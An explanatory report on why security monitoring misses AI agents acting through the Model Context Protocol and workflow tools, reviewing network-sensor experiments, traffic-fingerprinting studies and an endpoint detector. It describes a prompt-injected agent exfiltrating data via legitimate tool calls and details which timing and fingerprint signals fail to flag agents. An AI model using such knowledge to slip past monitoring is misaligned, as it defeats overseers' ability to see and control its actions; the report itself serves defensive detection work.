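# AI activity through the Model Context Protocol and workflow automation: why monitoring misses it and how it can be detected

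## How AI agents reach company data, and what monitoring normally watches

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. It can look up a customer, change a calendar entry or run a command, whereas a chatbot writes text for a person to read. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a working definition of an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a network service. This definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

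To be useful at work, an AI agent needs access to the company's mail, tickets, source code or customer records. It can get this access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, or through workflow automation products such as n8n, Zapier and Microsoft's Power Automate, which let users place a language model inside an automated process. Both routes mostly appear as encrypted web requests to known domains, made with valid credentials. Approved integrations between business applications look the same, so monitoring for unfamiliar software or destinations may have nothing to flag.

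### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP's *Specification* (2025) credits part of the idea to the Language Server Protocol, which gave code editors a common way to support many programming languages. MCP similarly lets a software maker write one connection that any compatible AI application can use.

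The AI application is the *host*. A *server* is any program that offers tools or data, wherever it runs. The host creates an internal connector, called a *client*, for each server it communicates with. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host is the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates one client for a server that the error-tracking company Sentry runs on its own platform, and another for a server on the user's machine that reads local files.

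Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that each server receives only the context it needs for the current request. This protects users by keeping, for example, a discussion of salaries from a weather server. It also means that an investigator who has only the server's log can see what the agent requested but not the conversation that led to the request.

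Servers can offer prompts, resources and tools, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2025) distinguishes by who controls them. Prompts are ready-made templates that a user picks, for instance from a menu. The application attaches resources, such as the contents of a file. The model decides when to invoke tools, which are functions that take actions or fetch information. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the people who build hosts always let a person refuse a tool call. The protocol cannot enforce this, according to the Model Context Protocol specification, which also tells implementers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution.

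### One tool call

Before an agent can use a tool, its client normally asks the server for a list. The server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema for the inputs, and the host puts this catalogue in front of the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a *tool call*: one request to run a named tool with given arguments. The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention by which one program asks another to run a function, written as structured text. Here is a call to an invented tool that finds a customer by email address:

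```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_customer",
    "arguments": { "email": "ana@example.com" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "sales-assistant",
        "version": "1.2"
      }
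    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of the message format. The client sets `id` to match the response to the request. `method` is the type of request, here an instruction to run a tool. Within `params`, `name` must exactly match a tool name from the server's list, and `arguments` holds the inputs in the format the tool's schema defines.

The `_meta` block contains the protocol version, the optional features that the client supports (none here), and the client's name and version. Clients should identify themselves unless configured not to. The name helps with debugging and compatibility, but it is self-reported and does not authenticate the client.

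The server's response repeats the `id` and contains a result, usually text such as the customer's record, with an error flag. The host passes this to the model, which may then call another tool. None of the fields above contains the employee's name, the model's name, or the instruction that prompted the call. If the server is remote, the credential sent with the web request may at least identify the user.

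### Two ways to carry the same message

A tool call leaves different traces depending on how it is sent, though its meaning stays the same. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the *stdio transport*, in which the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The client writes each message as one line of text to the server's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output, so no network traffic passes between them. If the server contacts an outside service to do its work, the network carries that service's ordinary traffic but no MCP messages.

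*Streamable HTTP* is the transport for remote servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server has a single web address, for example one ending in `/mcp`, and the client sends every message there as its own POST request, the standard web method for submitting data. The server replies with one JSON object or a short stream of events. Many conventional web interfaces use different addresses for different functions, so a list of addresses gives some idea of what a program did. With MCP, reading a record and deleting one can go to the same address by the same method, and the difference lies inside the encrypted request. (A revision of July 2026 also copies the tool's name into a web header for the benefit of gateways.)

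Remote servers accept the usual web credentials, including API keys, which are long secret strings that identify a program. The project recommends OAuth, which lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. All of these are *integration credentials*, which let one application act in another without a person logging in each time.

### How widely organisations use it

The project's announcement of the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python versions had each passed one billion total downloads. These counts show that MCP is a routine component of new software, but they are a poor measure of how many servers are in use because automated build systems download the same library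 repeatedly.

Other figures are closer to actual use. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were missing from the company's inventory. Developers are the heaviest users, so the share for a whole workforce is presumably lower. The same paper cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which software development accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads. Over that period, tools that change something rather than only read it grew from 27% to 65% of usage. This growth may matter more to defenders than the other figures.

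Agents can also generate a sizable share of one application's traffic. Austin Parker, director of AI strategy at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, says in the Model Context Protocol announcement that agents make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries there.

### Workflow automation and the AI node

A workflow product runs a prepared series of steps whenever a certain event, the *trigger*, occurs, such as a customer submitting a form or a message arriving in a chat channel. Each later step, which n8n's *Key concept glossary* calls a node, fetches, changes or sends data, or decides which branch the process takes. Ready-made connectors handle the details of each outside application. The user gives the product a credential for that application once, and the product stores it and uses it on every run. An *AI node* is a step that sends data to a language model and passes on the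 answer or acts on it. In an example from Microsoft's *Use your prompt in Power Automate*, the AI step produces a variable called "Text", and the next step posts it to a Teams chat.

*AI by Zapier* (Spector, 2026) describes two versions of a sales workflow, one without AI and one with it. Both start when a prospective customer fills in a form. The version without AI creates a deal in HubSpot, a customer database, and assigns it to a small-business sales representative if the customer's budget is under $20,000 or to an enterprise representative if it is larger. In the other version, an AI node weighs the customer's answer in a free-text field against the budget and assigns a score, which determines the representative. In both cases, HubSpot receives a new deal from the same integration.

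This kind of AI node only returns an answer. Zapier also sells an "agentic" kind, in which the user gives the model tools and the model decides which to call, in what order and how often. The model in either kind may run on the customer's own account with an AI provider or, according to Zapier's help pages, on a connection built into the product. If staff use the built-in connection, their company can't look for those calls in a provider account of its own.

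MCP and workflow products increasingly connect to each other. The AI Agent node in n8n can call tools on MCP servers. An outside agent can also use n8n itself as an MCP server to build, edit and run workflows. An agent can therefore create a workflow during a conversation, and once published, the workflow runs whenever its trigger fires, even after the conversation has ended.

### What security teams normally record

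Network monitoring has long relied on a rule of thumb: people browse in irregular bursts, while malicious software makes automated contact at regular intervals. Security staff call regular contact between malware and the server that commands it *beaconing*. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, points out that agents upset this assumption, since their traffic is machine-made and legitimate. The instruments that a company is likely to have already are these:

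- A web proxy, through which staff reach the internet, records which user or device contacted which destination, when, and how much data passed.
- Cloud application discovery compares such records with a catalogue of known online services and lists the services that staff appear to use.
- An intrusion detection system (IDS) inspects network traffic and records an alert when it matches a known attack pattern or looks unusual.
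- Endpoint detection software runs on an *endpoint*, meaning a laptop, workstation or server, and records which programs start, what started them, and which files and connections they open.
- An application audit log, which the business application itself keeps, records which account did what to which item and at what time.
- A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the logs of the other instruments and records an alert when a combination of entries satisfies one of its rules.

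Encryption limits what network tools can monitor. Sohail explains that without *TLS inspection*, in which a company gateway decrypts web traffic to check its content, an IDS can analyze little more than each connection's opening handshake and statistics about its timing and size.

Suppose the customer lookup shown earlier goes to a remote server. The proxy records a connection to that server's domain, and the endpoint software may record that the AI application opened it. If the server then queries the customer database, the database's audit log records a read by the account the server used. If the client and server communicate over stdio instead, their exchange never reaches the proxy, and the endpoint software records only that one program started another. These entries can all be accurate and still not show that a model chose to make the lookup.

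### Three situations to keep apart

People who say monitoring "misses AI" can mean quite different problems. One is the *unregistered tool*. An employee adds an MCP server to a code editor, or builds a workflow on a personal account, and nobody responsible for security knows it exists. This is *shadow AI*, the use of AI tools, agents or servers without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Canale and Soulis draw on more than a decade of research into unapproved software, which finds that people adopt it because they need tools faster than the IT department can supply them, and rarely out of malice.

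Survey evidence complicates this a little. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people cited in the same paper, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Not telling a manager about AI use is very different from trying to evade monitoring, but a company that relies on staff to declare their tools will probably get an incomplete list.

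With an *unmarked AI decision*, the company has approved the tool and knows the credential, but the records do not show that a model made the choice. In the sales example, the database log may show that the Zapier integration created a deal for an enterprise representative, but not whether that assignment came from a budget threshold or a language model. The application's designers built the log to record which account acted, which was enough for a conventional integration, and usually nobody is hiding the model's role. A better inventory would not help, because the tool is already on it.

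*Hijacked access* means that an attacker has taken over an approved tool or credential. The attacker may have stolen a token, or manipulated the agent itself through *prompt injection*, planting instructions in text that the agent will read. In Sohail's main scenario, a manipulated, privileged company agent sends out confidential data through legitimate tool calls. Its network traffic has the same structure as a healthy agent's, and only the content is harmful.

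The same server can move between these situations. An employee may install it in good faith without telling anyone, the security team may find and approve it, and an attacker may later steal its token. The inventory entry is still correct and the credential is still valid, so a defender has to judge the server by what it does.

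## What network sensors see of remote MCP traffic

Companies often start looking for unknown software by monitoring the network, because one sensor at the edge of the office network covers every machine behind it. For MCP, this can help only with remote servers, since messages over the stdio transport never reach the network.

An agent that uses a remote MCP server usually has two kinds of outside connection. One carries the conversation to and from the language model's provider, and the other carries tool calls and their results to and from the MCP server. Sohail measured simulated traffic between agents and MCP servers. The strongest results on recognising AI systems from encrypted traffic concern connections to model providers, so they may not apply to MCP.

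### What encryption leaves visible

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a connection, but a sensor can still record the network addresses and ports at both ends, the time and size of each packet, and the opening handshake, in which the two programs agree on how to encrypt. The sensor can't read the tool's name, its arguments, or the `/mcp` at the end of the server's web address, because all three travel inside the encrypted connection.

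The handshake gives some information about the software that opened the connection. The client first sends a message listing the encryption methods and options it supports, and different programs send different lists. The JA3 method condenses parts of this message into a short code, or fingerprint. Its successor, JA4+, sorts some of the entries first, which makes the fingerprint more stable. Sohail's test traffic came from a Python program using httpx, a common library for web requests. The program's JA3 fingerprint showed that it was not a browser, and matched nothing in a database of fingerprints linked to malware.

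Such a fingerprint mostly identifies the library. A script that downloads weather data and an AI agent would normally produce the same fingerprint if both used the same version of httpx with the same settings. A defender therefore learns that some program made the connection, but not whether a language model was directing it. (Sohail proposes a label in the handshake that would mark agent traffic.)

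The destination can be better evidence if the company recognises it. Canale and Soulis describe several reasons why a company may not recognise connections to language models. Many of these connections pass through a content-delivery network, whose shared machines also relay traffic for unrelated services, and some go through a relay with an innocuous name. The network sensor also doesn't record which process on a laptop opened the connection, and it records nothing from laptops outside the company network. All of this should apply to remote MCP servers too.

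### What decryption adds

With TLS inspection, an IDS can also read the content of each message. In the earlier customer lookup example, this includes the method `tools/call`, the tool name `find_customer`, the customer's email address and the client's self-reported name. Sohail's decrypting proxy also exposed method names and arguments, including terminal commands, database queries and paths to local files.

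This is a large gain because it lets the sensor tell a read from a deletion. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, a web header has carried the tool's name, but reading it still requires decryption because web headers also travel inside the encrypted connection. Sohail worked from the June 2025 version, which had no such header.

A decrypted tool call still lacks the instruction that prompted it, and what the server does next is visible only if that traffic also passes a sensor. Decryption also requires client programs to trust the gateway's certificate, or they will normally refuse to connect, and it leaves the company handling any personal data in the arguments. Sohail mentions the legal and computational burden of inspecting traffic broadly.

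### Eleven simulated traffic profiles

Existing tools may not react to MCP traffic even when they can read it. Sohail tested whether they do on a closed network of software containers, with a mock MCP server and a Python program that generated the traffic. No language model took part. The program spaced its requests according to probability distributions that Sohail chose to represent people, ordinary automation, malware and agents. The server answered with 500 to 2,000 bytes, a range meant to cover typical tool results.

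| Profile | Spacing or form of the requests | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Weibull distribution, shape 1 | A person browsing the web |
| P1 | Exponential distribution, mean 10 | Health checks and other background automation |
| P2 | Nearly constant | Malware contacting its server, modelled on the attack tool Cobalt Strike |
| P3 | Constant, about 10 requests a second | An attacker in a live command session |
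| P4 | Lognormal distribution, μ = 1.5, σ = 0.5 | One agent that waits for its model between tool calls |
| P5 | Constant, at machine speed | Several coordinated agents sending continuous requests |
| P6 | A burst followed by an idle period | A client's opening queries to a server |
| P7 | As P5, with 20% variation in timing | Coordinated agents with a less regular rhythm |
| P8 | Several requests sharing one HTTP/2 connection | MCP over a newer version of the web protocol |
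| P9a | Agent requests that carry a browser's name | A check on the effect of the stated client name |
| P10 | Lognormal spacing, large responses | An agent receiving large database results |

Each profile ran under three conditions: encrypted, decrypted by a proxy, and unencrypted from the start. The unencrypted condition was a control to separate the effects of encryption from those of the sensors. Each combination of profile and condition ran five times for 60 seconds, for a total of 165 runs and two hours and 45 minutes of traffic.

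Suricata, Zeek and RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics) are common network monitoring tools. Suricata is an open-source IDS that reassembles network traffic and compares it with a set of rules. Zeek turns traffic into logs, including one with an entry for each connection. RITA reads Zeek's logs and scores each pair of machines for beaconing.

The P0 control is weaker than Sohail's description of it as erratic and bursty suggests, because a Weibull distribution with shape 1 is identical to an exponential distribution. The timing profiles for human browsing and background automation can therefore differ only in their average rate.

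### No existing rule matched the messages

Sohail ran Suricata with the full Emerging Threats Open ruleset, which had 44,236 active rules. These rules detect known malware families and suspicious byte sequences. No profile produced an alert, whether the traffic was encrypted or decrypted.

In the unencrypted condition, P6 and P7 each averaged 0.25 alerts per run. Sohail inspected the captured packets and traced these alerts to a header that the traffic generator had left out, so they were not detections of malware. (Alert counts from five runs cannot average exactly 0.25, so there must be a small error in the reporting. It does not affect the conclusion.)

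Suricata unsurprisingly raised no alerts on the encrypted traffic, since it had little to compare with its rules. After decryption it had the whole message, and still no rule matched. A company that decrypts MCP traffic should therefore not expect many false alarms from these rules, but the rules also did not flag MCP tool calls for examination.

Sohail also concludes that unauthorised tool calls, remote commands and data theft over MCP will raise no Suricata alerts unless someone writes rules for MCP messages. This is very plausible for unauthorised calls, since a hijacked agent's messages can look just like an uncompromised agent's. But the experiment did not test the claim. Sohail does not report sending any known attack through a tool call, and the two malware profiles imitated malware's timing without its content. A tool argument containing a well-known exploit might match an existing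 rule. The finding covers only synthetic MCP messages that look ordinary.

### How RITA measures regularity

A beacon detector looks for contacts at steady intervals. The obvious measure of steadiness is the standard deviation of the intervals, which grows as they spread out from their average. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) describes an early attempt to use this measure, in which a single outlier could make the standard deviation so large that an automated connection no longer looked automated.

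RITA uses two measures that outliers affect much less, according to Sohail. Both rely on the middle of the data. A quarter of the intervals are shorter than the first quartile (Q1), half are shorter than the median (Q2), and three quarters are shorter than the third quartile (Q3).

*Bowley skewness* measures whether the intervals are lopsided:

(Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero if the median lies halfway between the first and third quartiles. A positive value means that the third quartile is further from the median than the first quartile is.

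*Median absolute deviation* (MAD) measures how much the intervals vary. It is the median amount by which the intervals differ from their median, whether longer or shorter.

If malware contacts its server exactly every 60 seconds, all three quartiles of the intervals are 60 seconds and the MAD is 0. The skewness formula then gives zero divided by zero, so a program needs a special rule. The sensible rule is to treat the intervals as symmetrical. Real networks add small delays. If the quartiles were 59.9, 60.0 and 60.1 seconds, the skewness would be (59.9 + 60.1 − 120) / 0.2 = 0, and the MAD would be around 0.1 seconds.

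The agent profile, P4, uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the interval follows a bell curve, here with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. This gives many moderate pauses and a few long ones, which is a reasonable guess at how an agent behaves while it waits for its model. With intervals in seconds, the median is e^1.5, or 4.48. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.6745 standard deviations from its mean, so Q1 is e^(1.5 − 0.337) = 3.20 and Q3 is e^(1.5 + 0.337) = 6.28. The skewness is (3.20 + 6.28 − 8.96) / (6.28 − 3.20), or about 0.17, and the MAD is about 1.47 seconds.

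The same calculation for P1, the background automation, gives a useful comparison:

| Timing pattern | Median interval | Bowley skewness | MAD | MAD as a share of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 60-second beacon | 60 s | 0 | 0 s | 0% |
| Single agent (P4) | 4.48 s | 0.17 | 1.47 s | 33% |
| Background automation (P1) | 6.93 s | 0.26 | 4.81 s | 69% |

By both measures, the simulated agent is less regular than a beacon but more regular than the simulated background automation.

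RITA combines its measures into a beacon score, which Sohail reports on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. Neither Sohail nor the project's README, Active Countermeasures' *RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics)*, gives the formula for the score or the minimum number of connections RITA needs to score a pair of machines. The README refers users to a configuration guide for adjusting the scoring.

A high score would not prove malice. *Hunting network beaconing using standard deviation* (rpargman, 2021), a post on Microsoft's community forum, describes searches for regular connections that found Cobalt Strike but also a few websites that refresh every 60 seconds.

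### Why the zero scores say little about agents

RITA gave all eleven profiles a beacon score of 0.0 under all three conditions. Sohail calls this the study's central finding and reads it as a detection gap for MCP traffic. But P2 and P3, the simulated malware, also scored 0.0, even though RITA's beacon score is meant to detect this kind of regular contact.

Sohail attributes these two zeros to a shortage of data. Each 60-second run of P2 or P3 produced fewer than 12 connection records in Zeek's log, and RITA reports 0.0 when there are too few records to calculate stable quartiles. A zero can therefore mean either that the traffic was irregular or that there were too few records to score it.

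The timing test therefore has no working positive control, meaning a case that the instrument should respond to and does. RITA's scores did not separate even the simulated malware from human browsing. If RITA had scored the malware high and the agents low, the difference would have been evidence about agents.

For the agent profiles, Sohail offers a different explanation. The lognormal intervals of P4 supposedly have high skewness and high MAD, which push the score towards zero because RITA's scoring suits steady malware. There are several reasons to doubt this:

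- P4's average interval is about 5.1 seconds, so a 60-second run contains only about 12 requests. P2 and P3 had too few records at roughly that number, and the same shortage could explain P4's score.
- A skewness of 0.17 is mild on a scale that runs to 1. If a score fell simply in proportion to skewness, this would lower it by about a sixth.
- Sets of a dozen random intervals differ from one another, so a score calculated from them should vary at least a little between runs. A score of exactly 0.0 every time looks more like the value RITA reports when it cannot calculate one.
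- P5, the coordinated agents, sends requests at constant intervals and also scored 0.0. A lognormal distribution cannot be the reason, because P5 does not have one.

The shortage of records in P3 is surprising because Sohail expected about 600 requests per run at that speed, and argued on this basis that 60 seconds was long enough. The likely cause of the shortage is that a program can send many requests over one open connection, which Zeek's connection log records as a single entry. If this happened in P3, RITA had almost no sequence of connections to measure, however regular the requests were. P5 may have had the same problem.

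Outside the laboratory too, an agent that keeps one connection open to its MCP server produces few connection records over a working day, so a tool that measures the time between connections has little data to analyze. RITA's separate feature for finding long connections may suit such agents better than the beacon score does, but Sohail reports no results from it.

Beacon detectors normally work with records much longer than sixty seconds. Active Countermeasures, the company behind RITA, says the tool examines communication over much longer periods than a single connection. In the most common setup, RITA imports new logs every hour into a growing dataset. The default search in Elastic's *Network Beaconing*, another detector, has covered six hours. Repeating a sixty-second run five times still doesn't produce one long observation, because each run is a separate record.

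In *Malware of the Day*, RITA's maker, Active Countermeasures, gives an idea of what a positive control would look like. The company ran a Cobalt Strike beacon at a steady 30-second interval for 24 hours. It expected 2,880 connections and found 2,859 at that interval, with three outliers at 2, 28 and 174 seconds. RITA rated the connection Critical. In a 60-second run, the same beacon would have made contact two or three times.

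These figures also show why RITA avoids the standard deviation. For the intervals in the demonstration, the standard deviation is about 2.7 seconds, almost entirely because of one 174-second gap, while the MAD is 0.

RITA also flagged the connection for an unusual browser name and a mismatched content type, so the demonstration does not test timing alone. Sohail mentions a separate calibration run on a published recording of malware traffic, but does not report the run's length or number of connections. A reference line at 0.85 in the chart of results comes from that run. Sohail labels the line as the threshold of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but gives CISA's threshold as 0.8 in the text. The difference does not affect the results because every score is zero.

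P7 and P9a were meant to test whether changing the timing or the stated client name would alter what the sensors report. Scores and alert counts were already at or near zero without these changes, so the two profiles could not show a reduction.

Even with a full day of traffic, RITA may well give MCP agents low scores, and agents that call tools only when a person asks for something would probably show no regular timing. Sohail describes the study as an initial characterisation. The next step is to repeat it with 24-hour recordings of real agents, alongside a beacon that RITA has been shown to detect. Until then, the study supports its finding about Suricata's rules much better than its finding about timing.

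### Recognising agents and models from encrypted traffic

Other researchers have had considerable success identifying AI systems without decrypting their traffic. They train a classifier on many labeled examples of each system's traffic. They present this as a threat to users' privacy, but a defender could in principle use the same techniques to find agents.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built AgentPrint to recognise 50 popular GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can create and share. They prepared 150 prompts for each GPT to trigger its main functions. An automated browser submitted the prompts while another program recorded the traffic, producing 7,311 labelled recordings. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction in every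 slice. A neural network learns to recognise each GPT from these counts.

Some patterns are obvious in a simple chart. When a GPT creates an image, for instance, a text description comes first, then a pause, then a large data transfer. A text-only conversation produces a fairly even flow of data.

In a *closed-world* test, where every conversation belonged to one of 50 GPTs, AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of the system's identifications of a given GPT that are correct with the share of that GPT's conversations it finds. A perfect score is 1. By comparison, random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. In a harder test that included conversations with other GPTs, the median F1 stayed above 0.80.

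Other test conditions also favoured fingerprinting. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time and that this traffic is independent of other browsing. They chose only GPTs with a special capability, such as running code or creating images, and discarded text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters. They also drew the training and test recordings at random from the same collection, so the score does not measure how well the fingerprints would work months later.

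A more basic limitation of AgentPrint is that it observed the connection between the browser and ChatGPT, while the GPTs' tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the classifier could detect only indirect effects of the tool calls, such as a pause before the answer. The score therefore does not estimate how well a sensor would recognise the traffic between an MCP client and its server.

Identifying the language model itself has produced even higher figures. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten downloaded models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, for a total of 60,000 interactions. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the share of interactions labelled correctly, averaged across the models), compared with 10% for random guessing.

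This works because the server sends an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Models differ in how they divide text into units, how fast they write and how they phrase their answers, which affects the size and timing of the pieces. The most informative features described *bursts*, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. In one analysis, these features alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all features together. The test prompts were not in the classifier's training data, so it had not simply memorised the traffic of particular questions.

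With 20 candidate models, accuracy was still about 92%. The classifier also distinguished two models built on the same base model, Qwen3-14B. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole deployed system, not just the model's architecture. An update to the model or its server software could therefore change the fingerprint and make a defender's old recordings less useful.

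In a related experiment, Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task and trained a classifier to recognise the kind of task. In some teams, all the agents communicated directly, and in others a central planner coordinated them. The classifier's accuracy was 83% when the training and test teams were organised the same way, but fell to 52% when they were organised differently.

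A company using these methods would need labelled recordings of every agent or model it hoped to recognise, and new recordings as the products changed. It would also have to isolate each conversation within office traffic, which Pouryousef and colleagues assume the observer can do correctly. Their models were fairly small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on one research server. Commercial models run on shared infrastructure whose speed varies with demand, which could make the timing less distinctive.

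A closed-world classifier can only assign traffic to the systems it was trained on, so it would mislabel a home-made agent as whichever of those systems the agent most resembles. If agents account for a small share of all connections, even a low error rate could produce many false alarms.

Correctly identifying the model behind a stream of traffic does not show which process requested it, which MCP servers were involved or what data the tool calls contained. It also would not reliably separate a hijacked agent from a healthy one, since both may run the same software with the same model. The methods look more promising for finding unregistered tools. If a machine in a department with no approved AI tools receives traffic that looks like a language model generating an answer, the security team at least knows which machine to examine.

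## Detecting agents and local MCP servers on the endpoint

With the stdio transport, an AI application and its local MCP server exchange messages through pipes, which are operating system channels for passing data between programs on the same machine. The server's software may be downloaded over the network, but this looks like any other download. A defender therefore has to examine the machine to find the server.

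### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a developer wants Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to use an MCP server that reads local files. The developer adds the command that starts the server to `claude_desktop_config.json`. Claude Desktop runs this command when it opens, often through `npx` or `uvx`, which download a package and run it. The endpoint then has a process tree with Claude Desktop at the top and the server below it. Canale and Soulis note that a working agent's process tree often also includes command shells and automated browsers.

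The configuration file remains after the application is closed. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Visual Studio Code each keep their own in known places in the user's profile. An entry shows that somebody set up the server, but not that it has ever run. Packages that the developer installed globally also remain on the disk. On Windows, Background Activity Moderator and Prefetch record which programs ran recently, but for a server written in Python they normally record only `python.exe`.

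Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a Windows endpoint into six layers. They compared a commercial agent, Claude Code, with a short Python script that they wrote to imitate an agent's behaviour:

| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, install path, publisher's signature | `claude.exe` in its usual folder | Only `python.exe` |
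| Runtime structure | Command line, parent and child processes, loaded modules | Running two kinds of command shell | Running one command shell |
| Network | Open connections and the service at the other end | Connection to Anthropic's model service | Connection to Anthropic's model service |
| Installation | Installed programs, editor extensions, packages | Editor extension, package and launcher script | Nothing |
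| Configuration and state | MCP server definitions, settings folders, downloaded models | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Windows execution records, dates of a tool's history folder | Recent activity in its project history | Nothing |

A software inventory can find Claude Code even if nobody has opened it for a week. The script is recognisable as an agent only while it runs, by its connection and its shell together, because either one alone is weak evidence.

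### The behavioural-twin argument

Endpoint security products often catch unknown malware by its behaviour, for example when a document editor starts a command shell. A similar rule for agents would flag any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that has an encrypted web connection and starts a shell, directly or through another process. However, ordinary development tools routinely match this rule. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell.

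Canale and Soulis turn this into a general argument. They describe the observable footprint of a running program *p* as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, which covers the shape of the process tree, the kinds of process in it, file activity, and the number, timing and volume of connections. The other part, ι(p), is identity, meaning any text that names a particular piece of software or service, such as a publisher, package name or web domain. Generic names like `python.exe` count as behaviour because they show the kind of process, not the product.

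Two programs *a* and *b* are *behavioural twins* if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector *f* that uses only β receives the same input for both programs, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

It is easy to make an ordinary automation script whose process activity matches an AI agent's. One of the test agents contacts Anthropic's service every five seconds and sends a harmless command to an open shell each time. Replacing Anthropic's address with that of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, turns the agent into an ordinary script with the same process tree and timing.

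Canale and Soulis call the proof trivial, and its practical importance depends on how closely real agents resemble real scripts. Since β includes timing and volume, exact matches may be rare outside a laboratory. A language model's answer usually arrives as a stream of small pieces, while a package index sends a file. An agent also tends to run its next command just after an answer ends. A detector that measured such details might separate many agents from ordinary automation without relying on service names, and the success of traffic classifiers makes this quite plausible. Canale and Soulis accept this and leave such a detector to future work, since their evidence is against simple rules about processes and connections.

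Identity alone has the opposite weakness, because a chat program and an agent may connect to the same model provider, and the connection does not show which one can run commands.

### How Agent Detector joins identity to behaviour

Agent Detector, the open-source Windows program that Canale and Soulis built, looks for both at once. They designed it to run every hour under SYSTEM, a Windows account with wide access to the machine. It relies on a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses of model services and related infrastructure. A scan works roughly as follows:

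1. The program collects the running processes, open connections, recently used domain names, installed software, configuration and execution history. Windows already holds all of this, so the scan sends nothing over the network.
2. It compares each process with the catalogue. An install path, package name or verified publisher's signature can identify a known tool.
3. It tries to name the service at the other end of each connection. Windows records the numerical address and the process that owns the connection, but not the domain name. The program therefore checks the DNS cache, a temporary list of domain names that the machine has looked up and the addresses it received. It also checks whether the address belongs to a range that a provider reserves for its model service. It ignores browsers, whose traffic the web proxy already covers.
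4. It looks for models running on the same machine, and for settings that send an agent's requests to an unusual address.
5. For every process that it has linked to a model, it checks whether there is a shell or interpreter among the children and grandchildren. If there is, it reports a probable agent.
6. It attaches each MCP server to the nearest process above it that uses a model. If there is none, it reports the server separately.
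7. It adds the evidence from installation, configuration and history, and produces one finding for each tool and user.

Because of this order, a shell counts as evidence only after something else has linked the process to a model. `npm install` also starts shells, but it connects to a package registry, so the scan does not examine them.

Each finding has a confidence rating. A connection to the reserved address range that Anthropic publishes is rated medium by itself. A connection to a shared content-delivery network, which several other providers use, is rated low, or medium if the process also has a shell. Low-rated findings never trigger a message to the user.

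The program detects a running MCP server by wording typical of MCP command lines. A home-made server started with `python tools.py` might not match, although an entry in a configuration file could still reveal it. The version that Canale and Soulis tested reads these files only in the user's profile. Many AI applications also read a configuration file inside a software project, such as `.mcp.json`, and the scan misses servers that appear only there. This seems a significant gap for development teams, since a project file can reach every developer who copies the project.

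### Twelve agents and nine ordinary programs

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows 11 laptop, which the first author also used for work. They wrote 12 synthetic agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most of these made a real connection to a model service but used an invalid key, so the service refused the request and no model ran. The test also included three AI components that are not agents by themselves: a process that loads model-running software, an MCP server alone, and a program that calls a model without any tools.

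Three of the nine benign cases were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' scripts against PyPI, the npm package registry and Microsoft Graph (the interface to Microsoft 365 data). Five were ordinary development tasks, such as copying a code repository or building a program. The last ran `git` commands in a loop, in a shell that had inherited a setting for a model's address.

Each case ran for about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis repeated the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and counted the result that occurred in most runs. For comparison, they ran a detector that knew only product names and two rules that used only behaviour:

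| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign cases flagged (of 9) | Twins among those flagged | AI components found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Any process with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
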